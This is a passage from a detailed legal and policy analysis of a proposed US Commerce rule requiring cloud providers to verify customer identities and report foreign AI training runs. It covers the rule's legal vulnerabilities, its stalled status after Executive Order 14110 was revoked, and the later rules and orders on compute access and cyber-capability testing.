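Under the case law the coalition cited, an interpretive rule spells out something that the existing text already compels or logically justifies. A rule that adds to people's obligations needs notice and comment, whatever the agency calls it. The technical conditions would have added to obligations, because they would have determined which training runs providers had to report under threat of large penalties. No specific number of operations, whether 10^26 or any other, follows logically from the phrase "potential capabilities".

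*Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which the coalition quoted for a different point, fits the facts well. The department had a regulation requiring strong enclosures for animals, and its officials interpreted it to require an eight-foot perimeter fence for dangerous animals. A federal appeals court held that the department could not derive the eight-foot figure from the word "strong" by interpretation and should have taken comments on it.

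BIS's preamble made its position harder to defend by calling the Secretary's determination a "binding interpretation". BIS might have relied on a separate exemption for rules involving a foreign affairs function, which the Treasury Department regularly uses for sanctions under IEEPA. A simpler remedy, which the coalition requested, was to publish the conditions in draft and take comments. BIS would then have had to repeat the process for each revision, which is awkward for a threshold that must be updated as AI advances.

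### The limits of IEEPA

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comment argue that the proposed rule went beyond what IEEPA allows. IEEPA gives the president power over transactions that involve a foreign interest in property. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to check everyone, including Americans dealing with an American company. CCIA and the coalition conclude that BIS was regulating purely domestic business.

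This argument is against identity checks. It has little direct force against the training reports, because every covered transaction involves a foreign person by definition. Even against identity checks, it may be too broad, because it would also apply to sanctions screening under the same statute. American banks screen their domestic customers to comply with sanctions because they cannot find the foreign ones otherwise.

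CCIA and the coalition also relied on an exception in IEEPA that bars the president from using the statute to regulate, directly or indirectly, the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders. Congress broadened the exception in 1994 to cover information in any format and by any means of transmission. BIS's definition of IaaS included content delivery networks and proxy services, which exist largely to move information. The coalition argued that expensive identity checks on these services' foreign users would regulate that flow indirectly. A federal judge relied on the same exception in 2020 when blocking Trump's restrictions on TikTok, so the argument against that part of the rule had some legal support.

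Training a model is different, since the customer is paying for computation. The customer sends data to the rented machines and downloads the finished weights, and a lawyer could argue that both are information. Neither CCIA nor the coalition made that argument. BIS could have replied that a report after the fact leaves the customer free to move both, although a court could have considered whether the word "indirectly" covers such a reporting requirement.

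## What became of the rule

As far as the public record shows, BIS has not finalized the proposed rule, withdrawn it, or published any technical conditions. US cloud providers therefore have no duty under section 7.308 to report foreign training runs. The most recent evidence on the rule's status is a summary of the Commerce Department's regulatory plans from July 2026.

### The rule on the government's agenda

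US agencies list the regulations they are working on in the Unified Agenda, usually twice a year. BIS listed the proposed rule at the final rule stage in the fall 2024 edition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). An agency uses that label when it plans a final rule or another final action as its next step, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026). The newsletter published its report on 30 December 2024, three weeks before the change of president.

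Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) omits the proposed rule from its spring 2025 list. The list still includes an entry on "Cloud Computing Products and Services", but that entry belongs to a separate programme on technology supply chains. The list does not cover "long-term actions", the category for rules on which an agency expects to do nothing for at least a year, so BIS may have moved the proposed rule there.

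The July 2026 summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the proposed rule among the department's long-term actions or among its withdrawn rules, which include some old BIS projects, such as export controls on brain-computer interfaces. This is weak evidence either way, because the law firm summarised only regulations that affect international trade, and agencies do not have to include regulations on foreign affairs in the agenda. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, gives the status as "processing consultation" and lists no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

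A proposed rule does not expire, so BIS could still issue a final version. But the comments and cost estimates date from 2024, and a court might object to a final AI rule that relied on evidence that old. Publishing a new draft for comment would be safer.

### The end of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the instructions to require training reports and to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities. Regulations already issued under an executive order can remain in force after it is revoked, but BIS had only proposed the cloud rule.

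It also ended the default threshold. The department had copied the definition of a dual-use foundation model into its draft, but not the threshold, so the definition does not depend on the order. If BIS made the draft final without changes, the defined term would have no compute threshold until the Secretary published one.

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. The AI half of the proposed rule fell within the scope of that review.

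The identity checks have a firmer legal basis. Trump's 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, still stands. Biden left it in place when he revoked some of Trump's other orders, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted, and the orders Trump revoked in January 2025 were Biden's. IEEPA and the declared emergency over foreign cyber attacks also remain in effect. The proposed rule's authority citation, which lists the laws and orders behind a regulation, includes Executive Order 13984 but not 14110. The statement of purpose in section 7.300 cites both, according to the copy in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, so BIS would have to amend at least that passage.

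BIS began work on the identity checks before Biden signed his order. It sent a draft to the White House for review more than two months earlier, on 16 August 2023, and its agenda entry that fall cited only Trump's order, according to Chemical Facility Security News. BIS presumably added the training reports during the review, which ended on 19 January 2024. It could remove the reports and keep most of the customer identification program.

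It is less clear whether BIS could still require the training reports. IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and an agency can use only those the president delegates. Trump's 2021 order delegated them to the Secretary of Commerce "as may be necessary to carry out the purposes of this order". BIS could argue that a foreign customer who trains a hacking model on rented servers is abusing American infrastructure, which the order was meant to prevent. But the order's specific instructions concern identity checks and restrictions on particular countries or customers. It does not mention AI training, and Biden evidently thought a separate instruction was needed. The president could remove the doubt with a short new order.

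Since 2024, the government has pursued the term's main ideas separately: reports on large training runs, limits on foreign use of American computing power, and tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack.

### Reports from American developers

In September 2024 BIS proposed a second reporting rule, this time for American companies. It would have required quarterly reports from any company that was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. A company that acquired a large enough computing cluster would also have had to report, even if it trained nothing. The cluster threshold was again 10^20 operations per second, but BIS specified that the count excludes sparsity, which settled one of the questions the default threshold had left open.

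This proposal avoided two weaknesses of the cloud rule. It used published numbers to determine whether a company had to report, so companies would not have had to interpret "technical parameters of concern". BIS would also have asked the developer directly about the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests, and the developer has that information. The proposal did not apply to foreign developers outside the United States, so it could not have replaced the reports that section 7.308 required.

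The reports would have been mandatory, but no final rule from BIS appears on the public record. Export Compliance Daily reported that the proposal was still at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 agenda, months after the revocation of Biden's order. It may have outlasted the order because it relied on the Defense Production Act, under which Commerce already surveys American industry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not mention the proposal in July 2026.

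### Foreign use of American computing power

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its next measure on foreign access, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule changed export controls to set up what would have been a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

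Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a cloud provider risked aiding an export violation when a foreign customer trained a model on American machines and then wanted to take the weights abroad. The provider was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if the rules required one, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Officials could have stopped the finished model from leaving the country, whereas under the 2024 proposal they would only have learned that the training was taking place.

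Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The regulations remained in place, unenforced, for another 18 months.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on training AI models for customers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It warned that existing export controls could require a licence if a company knew that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance covered cloud providers, but the licence requirement depended on the model's intended use, whereas the 2024 definition depended on what someone could do with the model.

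A binding rule on remote access followed on 19 November 2026. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), companies need a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public could comment until 19 January 2027.

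The rule applies to far fewer customers than the 2024 proposal, which covered all "foreign persons". Trade associations had suggested a similar limit, to "countries of concern", for the training reports. Because coverage depends on the customer's ultimate parent, a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule simply by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

It also takes much less computing power to trigger the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, compared with at least 25,000 for the default threshold. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

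BIS also addressed customers who spread their work over several sites by applying the limit to "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to work as one, as well as to single data centres. If the two sites in the earlier Virginia and Ohio example were abroad and served a Chinese company, the new rule would count them together, unlike the default threshold.

The new rule covers running a finished model as well as training one, which partly meets the objection from the CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen that BIS had looked only at training. It makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. In explaining the rule, BIS listed "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" and "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced models. However, the rule's test does not mention cyber attacks, and a provider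 does not have to judge whether a customer's model could help with any of these dangers.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after receiving its chips. In both cases the operator needs permission, whereas the 2024 proposal required only a report and let the customer continue.

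The rule does not appear to cover the central case in the 2024 proposal, such as a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. A licence is needed to export a chip or transfer it abroad, and BIS described the rule's aim as controlling computing power in foreign data centres, but the rented chips never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to report a large enough training run on them.

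The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not amend part 7 of title 15, where the defined term would have gone.

### Hacking ability as the test

On 2 June 2026, Trump returned to the question of which AI models are dangerous in cyber attacks when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps defend government networks, then decides what level of performance makes a model a "covered frontier model".

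The order does not limit the category by the developer's nationality or set a compute figure. A model qualifies through its results on the tests, which could handle several of the hard cases better than the 2024 definition does. The small model built for hacking could qualify if it were good enough at breaking into networks, and so could a frontier model that used fewer than 10^26 operations. A huge weather model would not qualify, and a chatbot whose only relevant skill is writing phishing emails probably would not either.

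The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered model. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order bars using this part to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have sought some similar information through cloud providers, under threat of penalties.

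Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify and has to ask. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the tests with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. Publishing the tests, however, would show attackers which skills the government considers most dangerous and would let developers train their models to score below the threshold.

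These tests would not have worked as the trigger for section 7.308. A cloud provider would have had to report a training run that was planned or under way, when there might be no model to test, and it normally has no access to the customer's model. A compute threshold was a poor guide to hacking ability, but it relied on things a provider could measure. The voluntary framework depends on developers coming forward, which a foreign intelligence service training a hacking model on rented American machines is unlikely to do.
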